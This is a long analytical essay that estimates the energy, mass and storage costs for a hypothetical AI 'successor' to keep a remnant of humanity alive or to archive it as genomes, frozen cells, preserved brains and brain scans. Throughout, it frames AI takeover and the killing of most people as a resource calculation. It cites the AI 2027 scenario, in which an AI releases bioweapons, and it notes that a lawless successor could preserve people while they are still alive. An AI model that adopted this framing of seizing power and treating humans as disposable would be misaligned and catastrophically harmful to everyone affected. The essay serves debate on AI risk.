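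The longest run at Lunar Palace 1 is the best evidence that such a system can be stable. It lasted from 10 May 2017 to 15 May 2018, according to Beihang University, which built the facility. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that eight volunteers took turns inside in two groups. The system recycled all of its oxygen and water and reached a "closure" of 98.2%, meaning that only 1.8% of the material the crew used came from outside. That percentage makes the system look more self-sufficient than it was, because it is measured by mass and most of the mass was water. More than a quarter of the food still came from stores.

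A successor could easily supply the missing 1.8%. Each person used roughly 20 kilograms of water, food and oxygen a day, so the shortfall is about 130 kilograms per person a year. A power failure would be more serious. When the experimenters cut the electricity, the plants stopped absorbing carbon dioxide, and its concentration rose by 250 to 310 parts per million every hour. Starting from 600 parts per million, it would have passed NASA's limit for the International Space Station in 15 to 19 hours. A habitat with more air per person would take longer to reach the limit, but every sealed habitat needs backup power and someone or something to keep repairing it.

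More recent work has concentrated on food. *Protein without farms*, a 2026 preprint comparing two leading strains of hydrogen-eating bacteria, proposes feeding them the carbon dioxide a crew breathes out. Leger and colleagues had to account for capturing carbon dioxide from outdoor air, where it is dilute, and this approach would avoid that step.

### How much a home in space weighs

Most of a space habitat's mass is radiation shielding. NASA's *Space Settlements* (1977) describes the Stanford torus, a rotating wheel for 10,000 people with a mass of about 10 million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per person. Nearly all of that is a thick layer of lunar rock around the outside. The International Space Station has a mass of about 420 tonnes and usually houses seven people, or 60 tonnes per person, but it has no farm and stays inside the Earth's magnetic field, which deflects much of the radiation.

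Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, has suggested giving everyone an apartment on a space station built from about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, or by his estimate a billionth of the Earth. Divided among eight billion people, that is 125 cubic metres each, or about 375 tonnes if the material is ordinary rock. Because rock is less dense than the Earth as a whole, the station would have only about half a billionth of the planet's mass. At the Stanford torus's 1,000 tonnes per person, the total would be 8 × 10^15 kilograms, or 1.3 billionths. Turchin's estimate is therefore right to within a factor of three. The successor wouldn't need to take the material from the Earth, since Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons, has a mass of about 10^16 kilograms.

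Things also wear out. Hickel and Sullivan estimate that decent living takes 3.27 tonnes of materials per person a year. At that rate, without recycling, people would take about 300 years to use materials equal to the mass of their habitat, but a successor with plenty of energy could recycle the waste.

Energy for construction is a larger item. A kilogram of rock needs at least 2.8 million joules to escape the Moon's gravity, so the 1,000 tonnes for one person's habitat needs 2.8 × 10^12 joules, as much as the occupant would use in eight or nine years at 10.5 kilowatts. The total for everybody is 2.2 × 10^22 joules, which is 37 years of humanity's present energy supply, or what the Sun emits in 60 millionths of a second. Once a swarm exists, the sunlight freed by moving people off the Earth could replace this energy in about five days.

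Moving the people could take longer than building their homes. At 100 passengers per flight, moving everyone would take 80 million flights, and with one launch every minute the last people would leave after about 150 years. Underground shelters avoid the flights, and the rock overhead replaces the shield, but people would remain on a planet that the successor may want to take apart.

### Keeping only a remnant

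All these costs shrink if the successor keeps fewer people. The minimum number depends on what could go wrong. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage to another star and found that a starting crew of 98 could sustain a population for the whole trip. The simulated crew follows rules about who may have children, to prevent inbreeding. Jean-Marc Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, reaches a similar number, 110, by calculating how many people it takes to do all the work of staying alive on Mars, from growing food to making tools, when each has limited working hours.

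Researchers who want to preserve genetic variety and leave a margin for disasters give much higher estimates. Lochran Traill, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook (2007) pooled estimates for 212 species, mostly animals, and found a median minimum population of 4,169. Cameron Smith (2014) concluded that a voyage lasting about five generations should start with 14,000 to 44,000 people, and recommended 40,000 so that the population could recover from a catastrophe.

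Salotti's limit would hardly matter to a successor whose machines did all the work. The genetic limits would still apply, but the successor could keep fewer people if it controlled their reproduction. Around a hundred people might last if they accepted strict rules about who has children with whom, whereas tens of thousands could mostly choose for themselves. The rejoinder to *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* suggests a few thousand, which falls between these figures. Frozen sperm, eggs or embryos would lower the number needed further.

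At 10.5 kilowatts each, 40,000 people need 420 megawatts, less than half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A group of 110 needs about 1.2 megawatts. Even an AI that had just taken control could supply the larger group using one part in 48,000 of the world's present energy. The mass needed also falls, but not quite in proportion, because smaller habitats have more surface to shield per person. At 1,000 tonnes each, 40,000 people would need 40 million tonnes, equal to a cube of rock about 240 metres on a side. A habitat for 110 people, shaped like the Stanford torus, would need about four and a half times as much shielding per person, or around half a million tonnes in all.

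Keeping only a remnant takes the fewest resources of any way to keep living humans. It would preserve the species, but a remnant of 40,000 would have room for only one in 200,000 of the people now alive. The rest would die unless the successor had first stored them in a form from which it could bring them back.

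## Storing genomes and cells to rebuild people later

The smallest archive that would let a successor grow humans again would hold genomes, the full sets of DNA that people inherit from their parents. Storing everyone's genome would take almost no energy. Raising adults from them would take about as much energy as keeping the same number of people alive for twenty years, so the archive saves energy only if the successor goes without people for longer than that or will probably never bring them back.

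### The size of a genome

DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, called bases, and each base on one strand has a fixed partner on the other. Two bits are enough to tell four letters apart, so every base pair takes two bits. The first human genome without gaps, which the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium presented in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, has 3.055 billion base pairs. Its size is

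3.055 × 10^9 × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 7.64 × 10^8 bytes

or 764 megabytes, slightly more than a music CD holds. A single genome in this form barely compresses any further, according to *Data compression for sequencing data*. People have two sets of DNA, one from each parent, but the sets are so alike that a list of their differences would add only a few megabytes. Files for eight billion people come to about 6.1 exabytes (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes).

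The archive would be much smaller if it held one reference genome and, for everybody else, only the differences, because any two people share about 99.5% of their DNA. *GDC 2* (Deorowicz, Danek and Niemiec, 2015) reports that one team stored the differences between James Watson's genome and the reference in 4.1 megabytes, and another team needed only 2.5. At 2.5 megabytes each, the whole population would take 20 petabytes (2 × 10^16 bytes), about 1/300 of the space that full files need. Deorowicz and colleagues saved more by looking for differences that many people share. Their program fitted 1,092 people's genomes, including both sets of chromosomes, into about 700 megabytes. At that rate, everyone alive would fit into about 5 petabytes. But reading one genome can require unpacking many others first, and damage to the reference would spoil every file. A successor could guard against such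 damage by keeping a thousand copies of the reference, which would take less than a terabyte.

Even 6.1 exabytes is less than a three-hundredth of what Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a detailed scan of one human brain.

### Glass, tape and synthetic DNA

Glass suits a genome archive because it stores data without power. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (Allison, Anderson and colleagues) describes a Microsoft system that uses very short laser pulses to write 4.8 terabytes into a square plate 12 centimetres wide and 2 millimetres thick. Full genome files for everyone would fill about 1.3 million plates weighing 80 tonnes. Storing only each person's differences from a reference genome would take about 4,200 plates weighing 260 kilograms.

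The laser uses 10.1 billionths of a joule per bit, so one person's full file takes 62 joules, less than a human body uses in a second. Even if the rest of the equipment used a hundred times as much, writing everyone's files would take less energy than humanity now uses in three seconds. One beam writes 25.6 million bits a second and would take 60,000 years to write them all, but a million beams would take about three weeks.

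*Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), a blog post on the system, reports that researchers heated samples to between 440 and 500°C and extrapolated from the rate of decay that the marks would survive for more than 10,000 years at 290°C, and longer at room temperature. They tested a cheaper glass that holds about 2 terabytes per plate. The post predicts that the technology will fail commercially because the lasers are expensive and the market for archives is too small to bring their price down. That would not stop a successor that built its own lasers and didn't need to sell anything.

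An archive of this kind already exists on a tiny scale. University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024) describes a glass disc that holds a complete human genome and is kept in a salt cave at Hallstatt, Austria. The largest discs hold 360 terabytes, so 56 of them could store everyone's genetic differences. The university expects the data to survive for billions of years. In Technology Networks' *5D Memory Crystal Could Preserve Human DNA for Billions of Years*, Peter Kazansky, who led the work, says his team encoded each base as one of four orientations of tiny structures in the glass. A successor that had made such an archive itself would know how to read it. The disc has a visual key for finders who know nothing about it, but Thomas Heinis, a data storage researcher quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In Case Humans Go Extinct, This Memory Crystal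 Will Store Our Genome*, doubts that they could work out how to build a reader.

Synthetic DNA stores data far more densely than glass. El-Shaikh, Seeger and Heinis (2026), in *An Economic Analysis of DNA-based Data Storage Systems*, put its capacity at 455 exabytes per gram, so files for the whole population would weigh 13 milligrams. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, estimates that information about humans would need "only several milligrams" of material, which is about right at that density. In practice the archive would be bulkier. Blocks and Files' *DNA Data Storage* gives a realistic figure of hundreds of petabytes per cubic centimetre, at which the archive would be the size of a few dozen sugar cubes at most.

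Writing data into DNA is extremely expensive, and estimates of the price vary widely:

| Source | Cost of writing one megabyte |
|---|---|
| *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage* | at least $70 |
| Blocks and Files | about $100 |
| *Large‐Scale Distribution of Physical Data Using DNA‐of‐Things Technology in Newspaper Printing* | about $500 |
| El-Shaikh and colleagues | $19,588 |

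The highest figure comes from a curve fitted to past prices, which gives about half a cent per base for 2025. The $500 figure assumes a hundredth of a cent per base. Even at $70 a megabyte, storing everyone's full files in DNA would cost $430 trillion, whereas tape at $16 per terabyte would hold them for about $100 million. El-Shaikh and colleagues calculate that on present trends DNA won't match the cost of tape-based archives until 2332, though tape has to be replaced at least every few decades.

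A successor could avoid nearly all of this expense by storing people's DNA. A dried drop of blood contains hundreds of thousands of copies of a person's genome.

### Living cells have to stay cold

Nobody can yet make a person from a file or a dried blood spot. The University of Southampton acknowledges this and notes that the scientists who made a synthetic bacterium in 2010 put its DNA into an existing cell. The successor would have much less to invent if it had an archive of living cells.

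Zoos and conservation groups have kept such archives for decades. The San Diego Frozen Zoo, founded in 1975, holds more than 10,000 living cell cultures, eggs, sperm and embryos from nearly 1,000 kinds of animal, according to *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation*. Scientists can turn frozen skin cells into stem cells, or clone an animal from them by putting a cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Eggs tend to survive freezing less well than sperm or loose cells, and samples without good records may be useless, according to *Integrating Assisted Reproductive Technologies, Biobanking, and Genomic Rescue for Endangered Wildlife*. Conservationists treat these archives as a fallback, and *iPSC Technology* calls the Frozen Ark, a project to preserve the cells of endangered animals, a "Plan B" and no substitute for preserving species.

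Frozen cells must be kept cold constantly, usually with liquid nitrogen at −196°C. A large freezer holds roughly 40,000 vials and boils off around 10 litres of nitrogen a day, which takes about 4 kilowatt-hours to replace. Storing one vial per person would take 200,000 freezers and 34 megawatts, or about 4 thousandths of a watt per person. A living body uses 25,000 times as much power. But if the nitrogen supply failed for more than a few weeks, the cells would thaw and die.

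The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway can preserve plant seeds without electricity, but mammal sperm, eggs and embryos normally need an uninterrupted supply of nitrogen, according to *Assessing the tolerance to room temperature and viability of freeze-dried mice spermatozoa*. That study found that freeze-dried mouse sperm can last for long periods at room temperature. However, sperm contain only half a genome and still need an egg.

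In *Safeguarding Earth's biodiversity by creating a lunar biorepository*, Hagedorn, Parenti and colleagues propose storing frozen animal skin samples on the Moon. Craters near the poles that never get sunlight would keep cells frozen without power or liquid nitrogen, according to the University of Minnesota's *Scientists propose plan to store bio samples on the Moon*. The remaining danger is radiation, because frozen cells cannot repair the DNA it damages. Hagedorn told BBC Science Focus, in *Scientists are planning to build a giant 'bio vault' on the Moon*, that samples at least two metres underground could be stable for centuries. At one 2-gram vial per person, samples from everyone alive would have a mass of 16,000 tonnes.

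Glass should outlast frozen cells, so a careful successor might store everyone's genome in glass and also keep a few thousand vials of frozen cells and eggs in which to use those genomes.

### What a genome leaves out

A genome contains nothing that a person has learned. Identical twins start life with almost the same DNA but form different memories, and twin studies attribute only about half of the variation in personality to genes. Anyone grown from a stored genome would be a much younger twin of the person who supplied it. If an AI does decide to kill people, Turchin asks it to freeze or scan their brains first, because the brains might preserve their memories.

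A genome also leaves out the microbes that people pick up from their mothers and surroundings. A human body contains roughly as many bacterial cells as human ones. Their genomes would take little space, since a typical gut bacterium has about a thousandth as much DNA as a person. But the successor would have to store these genomes separately and revive the bacteria too.

Written culture also takes little space to store. Google counted about 130 million different books, and at a megabyte each they would fit on 27 of Microsoft's plates. But much of what people know, including how to comfort a baby or run a village, passes from person to person without being written down. The first recreated children would have to learn such things from machines.

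DNA cannot build a baby by itself. It needs an egg, and the embryo then needs a womb, or something that does the same job, to supply food, oxygen and hormones at the right times.

### From a file to an adult

A successor that had only files would begin by making DNA. Current methods reliably produce pieces of 100 to 300 bases, so one person's two sets of chromosomes would take at least 20 million pieces, which the successor would then have to join in the right order. At a hundredth of a cent per base, the pieces alone would cost about $600,000. At today's average energy use per dollar of world output, making them would take about 3 × 10^12 joules. Editing one stored cell line would be far cheaper, because people share about 99.5% of their DNA and the successor would change only the parts that differ. With frozen cells from the person, it could skip both making and editing DNA.

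The energy needed for gestation is harder to estimate because no one has carried out a whole pregnancy in a machine. In 2017 Emily Partridge, Alan Flake and colleagues in Philadelphia kept very premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in fluid-filled bags, with the umbilical cord connected to an artificial lung. In 2021 Alejandro Aguilera-Castrejon, Jacob Hanna and colleagues in Israel grew mouse embryos in rotating bottles from about day 5 to day 11 of a pregnancy that normally lasts about 20 days. If a successor built a machine that could complete a human pregnancy, and it drew 1 kilowatt for nine months, each baby would take 2.4 × 10^10 joules.

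Raising the child takes far more energy. A person in a sealed habitat needs about 10.5 kilowatts if the food is grown in today's less efficient vertical farms, which comes to 6.6 × 10^12 joules over twenty years. Small children eat less than adults, but they need carers. A machine that drew 500 watts to look after each child would add 5% to the total.

| Item | Energy per person | Equal to a living person's upkeep for |
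|---|---|---|
| Writing the full file in glass | 62 J | 6 thousandths of a second |
| Sequencing a sample (rough guess) | 4 × 10^6 J | 6 minutes |
| Keeping frozen cells for 1,000 years | 1.3 × 10^8 J | 3.5 hours |
| Gestation in a 1-kilowatt machine | 2.4 × 10^10 J | 26 days |
| Synthesising the whole genome at today's prices | 3 × 10^12 J | 9 years |
| Raising a child to the age of twenty | 6.6 × 10^12 J | 20 years |

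Revival takes nearly all the energy, and most of that goes to raising the revived people to adulthood. Failed attempts would add little if they failed early. Most cloned animal embryos die before birth, but even ten failed pregnancies for each baby would add less than a year's upkeep. Twenty years of upkeep for eight billion people would take 5.3 × 10^22 joules, equal to 88 years of humanity's present energy supply or the Sun's output over about 0.14 milliseconds.

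### Keeping people or recreating them

In *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, Miller and colleagues argue that a successor should keep humanity because it might later find a use for people, and that bringing them back "would likely be a costly endeavor". The rejoinder is that bringing people back may not cost more than keeping them.

Neither text gives any arithmetic, but it is short. Let P be a living person's upkeep, t the number of years the successor would otherwise go without people, and p the chance that it brings them back at the end. Keeping someone alive costs P × t, while recreating someone costs about twenty years of upkeep, which the successor pays only if it goes ahead. Ignoring the tiny cost of the archive, keeping is cheaper when

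P × t < p × P × 20 years, or p > t / 20 years

The power needed to support one person, P, cancels out of the comparison because recreated children need food and air too. Better food technology would reduce the energy needed for both options without changing the break-even point. If the successor would want people back after ten years, keeping them alive takes less energy only if the chance of revival is above 50%. For a gap of more than twenty years, recreating people takes less energy even if revival is certain. Keeping eight billion people in habitats for a century would take 2.7 × 10^23 joules, five times as much as raising eight billion new ones.

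A successor probably wouldn't know when it might need people. If the chance is the same every year, the average wait in years is one divided by that chance. Keeping people alive therefore saves energy over rebuilding them later only if the successor puts the chance above 5% a year, which means an average wait of less than 20 years.

So the rejoinder's doubt that recreating everyone would cost more is justified, unless the gap is short or revival takes much longer than one childhood. Synthesising every genome at today's prices would move the break-even point from 20 years to about 29. If rebuilding a working society took three generations, the break-even point would be about 60 years.

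Keeping people alive takes even more energy if the Earth is also left untouched. Once a Dyson swarm exists, the Earth receives 21 megawatts of sunlight per person that the successor could otherwise collect. Building someone a place in a space habitat and raising them there would take about 9.4 × 10^12 joules of electricity. Solar panels could generate that much from one person's share of the sunlight in about two weeks, after losses.

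Chakrabarti applies the argument to the whole biosphere, where it is stronger. Storing the data would be easy, since nine million species at a gigabyte each would take only 9 petabytes. But the energy needed to recreate something that lives on sunlight is roughly the sunlight it uses while growing back, and forests and soils can take centuries. If the biosphere needed 500 years to recover, keeping it alive through any shorter gap would use less energy than recreating it, provided the successor was certain to want it back.

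According to both letters, recreated humans would also be less inclined to trust the successor. That seems likely for people who remembered what had happened, but people grown from genomes would know only what their carers taught them.

More seriously, the formula assumes that revival would work. Turchin expects that an AI that had kept information about people could later revive them, but nobody has shown that this is possible. He also points out that a successor that spares humanity can still reverse its decision, but one that has killed everybody may not be able to. Keeping people alive is therefore partly insurance against being unable to bring them back, and keeping only a few thousand, as the rejoinder suggests, would take far fewer resources.

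Small groups also change the break-even point, because some costs of revival stay the same however many people the successor wants. Suppose that developing artificial wombs and running the laboratories takes a gigawatt for ten years, or 3.2 × 10^17 joules. That would keep eight billion people alive for about an hour, 40,000 people for 24 years, or 110 people for nearly 8,700 years. Adding it to the twenty years of upbringing gives these minimum chances of revival at which keeping a group costs less than recreating it:

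| Years without people | All eight billion | 40,000 people | 110 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.3% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 50% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 46% | 0.2% |
| 40 | never cheaper | 91% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | never cheaper | never cheaper | 12% |

The gigawatt figure is a guess, but any large fixed power requirement has the same effect. The case for keeping people as a hedge is strongest for the smallest self-sustaining group, and it gives a successor little reason to keep everyone else.

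A living remnant would also make the archive easier to use. Its members could carry babies and bring up children, so the successor would not need artificial wombs, and human language and customs would survive without a break. A population of 40,000 that doubled every 25 years would reach eight billion in about 440 years.

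## Storing brains as preserved tissue or digital scans

To bring back particular people with their memories, the successor would have to keep their brains as tissue or as scans detailed enough to show how the neurons connect. Preserving the tissue takes very little energy. Scanning one person's brain with today's microscopes would take about as much energy as keeping that person alive for 300,000 years.

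### Fixation and vitrification

A brain begins to decay within minutes of losing its blood supply. Chemical fixation stops the decay with aldehydes such as formaldehyde, which bind proteins together and set the tissue into a firm gel. Neuroscientists routinely fix tissue before putting it under an electron microscope. Fixation kills every cell, so nobody could revive a fixed brain just by warming it.

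Vitrification preserves tissue by cooling it until it hardens into a glass. Ordinary freezing fills tissue with ice crystals that crush the cells, so technicians first replace much of the water with antifreeze. The mixture then hardens below roughly −120°C without forming crystals. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, every 10°C of cooling halves the speed of chemical reactions. In liquid nitrogen, at −196°C, the speed has halved 22 times, so decay that would otherwise take one second takes 48 days.

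Fixation alone does not keep a brain intact for centuries, and antifreeze draws water out of an unfixed brain so quickly that the tissue shrivels. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy published in 2015, combines fixation and vitrification. It fixes the brain first, which leaves time to add the antifreeze slowly, and then vitrifies it.

Fixed tissue may not need such extreme cold. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, a 2026 post by a founder of the preservation company Nectome, describes storing half of a fixed rat brain at −32°C, which ordinary industrial freezers can reach. Embedding a brain in plastic resin could make cold storage unnecessary, but so far this has worked only on brains no larger than a mouse's.

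Harms writes in *Nectome* that the company's early-bird price in 2026 is as little as $20,000 per person, a theoretical 92% discount, which implies a full price of about $250,000. Much of that pays for skilled staff and a small company's overheads, so the price is a poor guide to what a successor would spend.

### Whether the synapses survive

Synapses are the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The usual test of a preserved brain is whether it is "traceable", meaning that someone could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins. The Brain Preservation Foundation offered a prize for preserving a whole mammal brain to this standard in a form fit for long storage. The foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* recounts that McIntyre's team won it for a rabbit in 2016 and later for a pig. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who founded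 the organisation, watched the work for three days and then imaged randomly chosen samples at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres; a synapse is about 100 nanometres wide. Nobody can yet image a whole brain in such detail, so he could check only samples.

In those experiments the pumps took over from the heart while the animal was unconscious but still alive. The law forbids this with people, so preservation has to wait until after death, and the delay does great damage. Nectome's post gives a limit of 12 minutes between the heart stopping and the start of preservation. The company's preprint, *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026), gives about 14 minutes and reports traceable pig brains within that time. Nectome's best human brain came from a man whose preservation began about 90 minutes after he died, and Hayworth does not think it is traceable. A successor that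 ignored the law could begin while people were still alive, as the prize-winning experiments did with animals.

There is less evidence on long storage. Nectome kept the other half of the rat brain in an oven at 60°C for twelve hours, and it looked almost as good as the cold half. By the rule that reaction rates halve with every 10°C of cooling, this is equivalent to about ten months at −32°C. The expectation in the preprint that brains would last thousands of years is based on chemical reasoning that no such test has checked.

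Antifreeze can also soak into a brain without pumps, but slowly. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports that, on CT scans, it took about ten months to spread evenly through a whole human brain. Brains frozen too early had what looked like ice damage in the white matter.

There is less evidence that vitrification without fixation keeps the brain's wiring traceable, but it might leave cells able to work again. Fahy and colleagues (2026) vitrified whole rabbit brains and saw no ice damage, but the brains shrank enough to obscure fine detail. Samples from one human brain showed mostly intact cells and synapses. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review of that work, notes that the team could only partly reverse the shrinkage in rabbits and has not yet shown that the wiring is traceable.

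German, Akdas and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, vitrified and rewarmed tissue from the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found that its synapses could still strengthen with use, a process that many neuroscientists think underlies learning. *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices* reports that the team later vitrified a whole mouse brain, that function did not fully return, and that the antifreeze caused some of the damage.

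The preservation method affects the cost of revival. A successor that could warm a vitrified brain and connect it to a new body would not have to scan the brain. To revive a fixed brain, the successor would have to either scan it or undo the fixation molecule by molecule.

### Eight billion brains in one cold store

A human brain takes up about 1.3 litres and weighs about 1.4 kilograms. Eight billion of them would weigh 11 million tonnes and fill 10.4 million cubic metres, a cube about 220 metres on a side. Containers and gaps might double the volume, making the cube about 275 metres on a side.

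Storing brains in small freezers would be wasteful. A liquid-nitrogen freezer of the kind used for cells might hold 250 brains. About 15 litres of nitrogen per brain would boil off each year, and replacing it would take about 0.7 watts per brain. Eight billion brains would need 32 million freezers and 5 gigawatts of power.

A single large store would need far less, because heat enters through the walls while the brains fill the inside. A cube of side L has a surface of 6L² and holds L³/v brains, where v is the volume of one brain. If q watts leak through each square metre, the heat reaching each brain is

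6L²q ÷ (L³/v) = 6vq/L

Doubling the side of the cube halves the heat leaking in per brain. With a metre of ordinary foam insulation, about 5.4 watts would pass through each square metre of wall at −196°C, or 1.6 megawatts for the 220-metre cube. Removing that heat at the efficiency of today's liquid nitrogen production would take about 14 megawatts of electricity. That is less than 0.002 watts per brain, nearly 400 times less than in small freezers. At −32°C, the whole store would need about a quarter of a megawatt.

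A large store is also safer when the power fails. A laboratory freezer would warm up within weeks, but the cube holds so much cold material that its average temperature would take more than 15 years to rise to −120°C. The brains nearest the walls would warm much sooner.

Preserving a brain would take little energy, but preserving everyone's would require many machines. Nectome's procedure lasted nine hours for a rat. If a machine drew 1 kilowatt for nine hours and the brain took up about 0.7 kilograms of antifreeze, the pumping, chemicals and cooling might use 10^8 joules. The same energy would keep a person alive for less than three hours in a sealed habitat that used 10.5 kilowatts per person, with today's less efficient vertical farms. Preserving all eight billion people would use about as much energy as humanity now uses in half a day. At nine hours per brain, finishing in ten years would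 take about 820,000 machines running continuously, and finishing in a single day would take about three billion.

### How much data a scan contains

A brain scan is made up of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A voxel 10 nanometres on a side has a volume of 10^-24 cubic metres, so a 1.2-litre brain contains 1.2 × 10^21 of them. At two bytes each, they take up 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10^21 bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The largest real sample is about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues imaged in 2024. They collected 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes), which scales up to about 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain.

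One program has compressed images of brain tissue to 1/128 of their original size without spoiling later attempts to trace the neurons. At that rate, a scan of a human brain would take about 19 exabytes (1.9 × 10^19 bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues expect a stored scan to take between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression, and two or three times as much with backups.

A petabyte, the low end of that range, is too small for images but could hold a list of connections. Thirty-seven bits, or just under five bytes, can identify any one of 86 billion neurons. If the list used ten bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses, about half to identify a neuron and half to record the synapse's strength and type, it would fill exactly a petabyte. A person may have up to ten times as many synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues think early projects will have to keep much more than such a list,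 because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs.

Digital scans of eight billion brains would take up yottabytes. A yottabyte is 10^24 bytes, and the world's total digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes, or 0.016 yottabytes.

| Size of one scan | Total for eight billion | Compared with world storage | Microsoft's glass, per person | Synthetic DNA, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
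| 1 petabyte | 8 yottabytes | 500 times | 13 kg | 2 millionths of a gram |
| 19 exabytes (128-fold compression) | 150,000 yottabytes | 9 million times | 240 tonnes | 0.04 g |
| 100 exabytes | 800,000 yottabytes | 50 million times | 1,300 tonnes | 0.2 g |
| 2.4 zettabytes (uncompressed) | 19 million yottabytes | 1.2 billion times | 31,000 tonnes | 5 g |

All the storage in the world could hold six uncompressed scans, or about 850 at 128-fold compression.

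In an online debate about whether an AI would spare people, one participant suggested that "a few yotta bytes" in cold storage would be enough for humanity's genomes and connectomes. The genomes would fit easily, since everyone's full files would take about a millionth of 8 yottabytes. The connectomes would fit only if each took about a petabyte, the lowest size in the range. At 128-fold compression, they would need tens of thousands of times more storage than the participant suggested.

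Genome archives can shrink much further by storing only the differences between people. Nobody has shown that this would work for connectomes. Two people's DNA lines up letter by letter, but their neurons do not match one to one.

### Disks, glass and DNA

Running hard drives would be a very poor way to archive scans because they use so much power. A 30-terabyte drive weighs about 0.7 kilograms and draws around 8 watts. A 1-petabyte scan would need 33 drives drawing about 270 watts, more than a living body uses. A 19-exabyte scan would need 5 megawatts, nearly 500 times the power needed to keep a person alive in a sealed habitat. To save power, the successor would have to use storage that draws little or no power when idle.

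Glass could store the scans, but it would be heavy. A 1-petabyte scan in Microsoft's glass plates would have about nine times the mass of the brain scanned. If each scan took 100 exabytes, one person's plates would have more mass than the Stanford torus's 1,000 tonnes of habitat per resident, and the plates for everyone would have about the same mass as Phobos. Writing a 19-exabyte scan would take 1.5 × 10^12 joules for the laser pulses alone, as much energy as four and a half years of a living person's upkeep. One beam would need nearly 190,000 years to write the scan.

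DNA storage would solve the problem of mass. Even with a 19-exabyte scan for each of eight billion people, the DNA would weigh about 330 tonnes in total. But at $70 a megabyte, the lowest current estimate for writing DNA, one such scan would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Preserving the brain itself avoids that cost, since it already holds the same information in 1.4 kilograms of tissue.

### The cost of making the scan

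Dollar estimates have fallen fast, but they cover very different things. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost and time needed to map the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) summarises the estimate as $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing, and up to 17 years of work. Checking costs so much because software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two together, and correcting a single neuron can take 40 hours or more.

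Schons now thinks $100 million and five years would be enough for a mouse brain. He bases this on three advances. Swelling the tissue in a gel makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes, protein labels give each neuron its own colour code, and an AI system called PATHFINDER does most of the checking. But PATHFINDER handles about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, so one human brain would take two million years of continuous processing.

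For humans, Schons multiplies by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first brain and tens of billions for each later one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, uses the same $100 billion as the budget for a human connectome. It extrapolates the falling cost per neuron to roughly $1 by 2030, which would put a brain's 86 billion neurons at $86 billion. That trend combines costs for worms, flies and fish with hoped-for costs for mammals. Schons estimates that checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents today, so the cost for mammals would have to fall about a thousandfold to reach $1.

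The sum also depends on imaging becoming cheaper. An advanced electron microscope with 91 beams records at most about 200 million voxels a second over long periods. One such microscope would take 190,000 years to scan a human brain, and the microscope time would cost $1.7 trillion at today's lowest rate of $1,000 an hour.

To scan a brain, a successor would mainly need machine time. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 electron microscopes would need a decade to image one human brain, which comes to 300,000 machine-years. A microscope with its vacuum pumps and cooling might draw 10 kilowatts, about the same as a living person's upkeep. At that rate, one scan would use about 10^17 joules, enough to sustain a person for 300,000 years. The computing needed to trace the neurons would add to this.

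| Item | Energy per person | Equal to a living person's upkeep for |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the brain (rough guess) | 10^8 J | 2.6 hours |
| Keeping it at −196°C for 1,000 years in the shared cube | 6 × 10^7 J | 1.5 hours |
| Scanning it with today's electron microscopes | 10^17 J | 300,000 years |
| Writing a 19-exabyte scan in glass (laser pulses only) | 1.5 × 10^12 J | 4.6 years |

Scanning everybody would take 8 × 10^26 joules. That is about as much energy as humanity would use in 1.3 million years at its present rate, or as the Sun emits in two seconds.

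A successor would surely build better microscopes, but scanning would have to become about 3,000 times more energy-efficient before a scan used less energy than keeping a person alive for a century. One existing light microscope for swollen tissue records 946 million voxels a second and costs no more than $250,000, but its images are far too coarse to trace every neuron. If a sharper version ran at the same speed on 2 kilowatts, a scan would use about one-fortieth of the energy it does today.

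### Preserving first and scanning later

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In one, AI takes over and, in mid-2030, releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035, rings of satellites circle the Sun, and a memory bank holds the genomes and brain scans of humans and other species.

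Scanning eight billion brains with today's microscopes would take so much energy that even industry running at 10^16 watts, which would warm the Earth by about 6 kelvins, would need some 2,500 years. To finish within a year at that power, the AI would need machines about 2,500 times as efficient. It would also have to reach billions of bodies within minutes of death, because the wiring appears to be untraceable even in the best-preserved human brain so far, which was preserved after 90 minutes. A superintelligence might be able to infer wiring that today's researchers cannot follow, but nobody knows how much of it survives.

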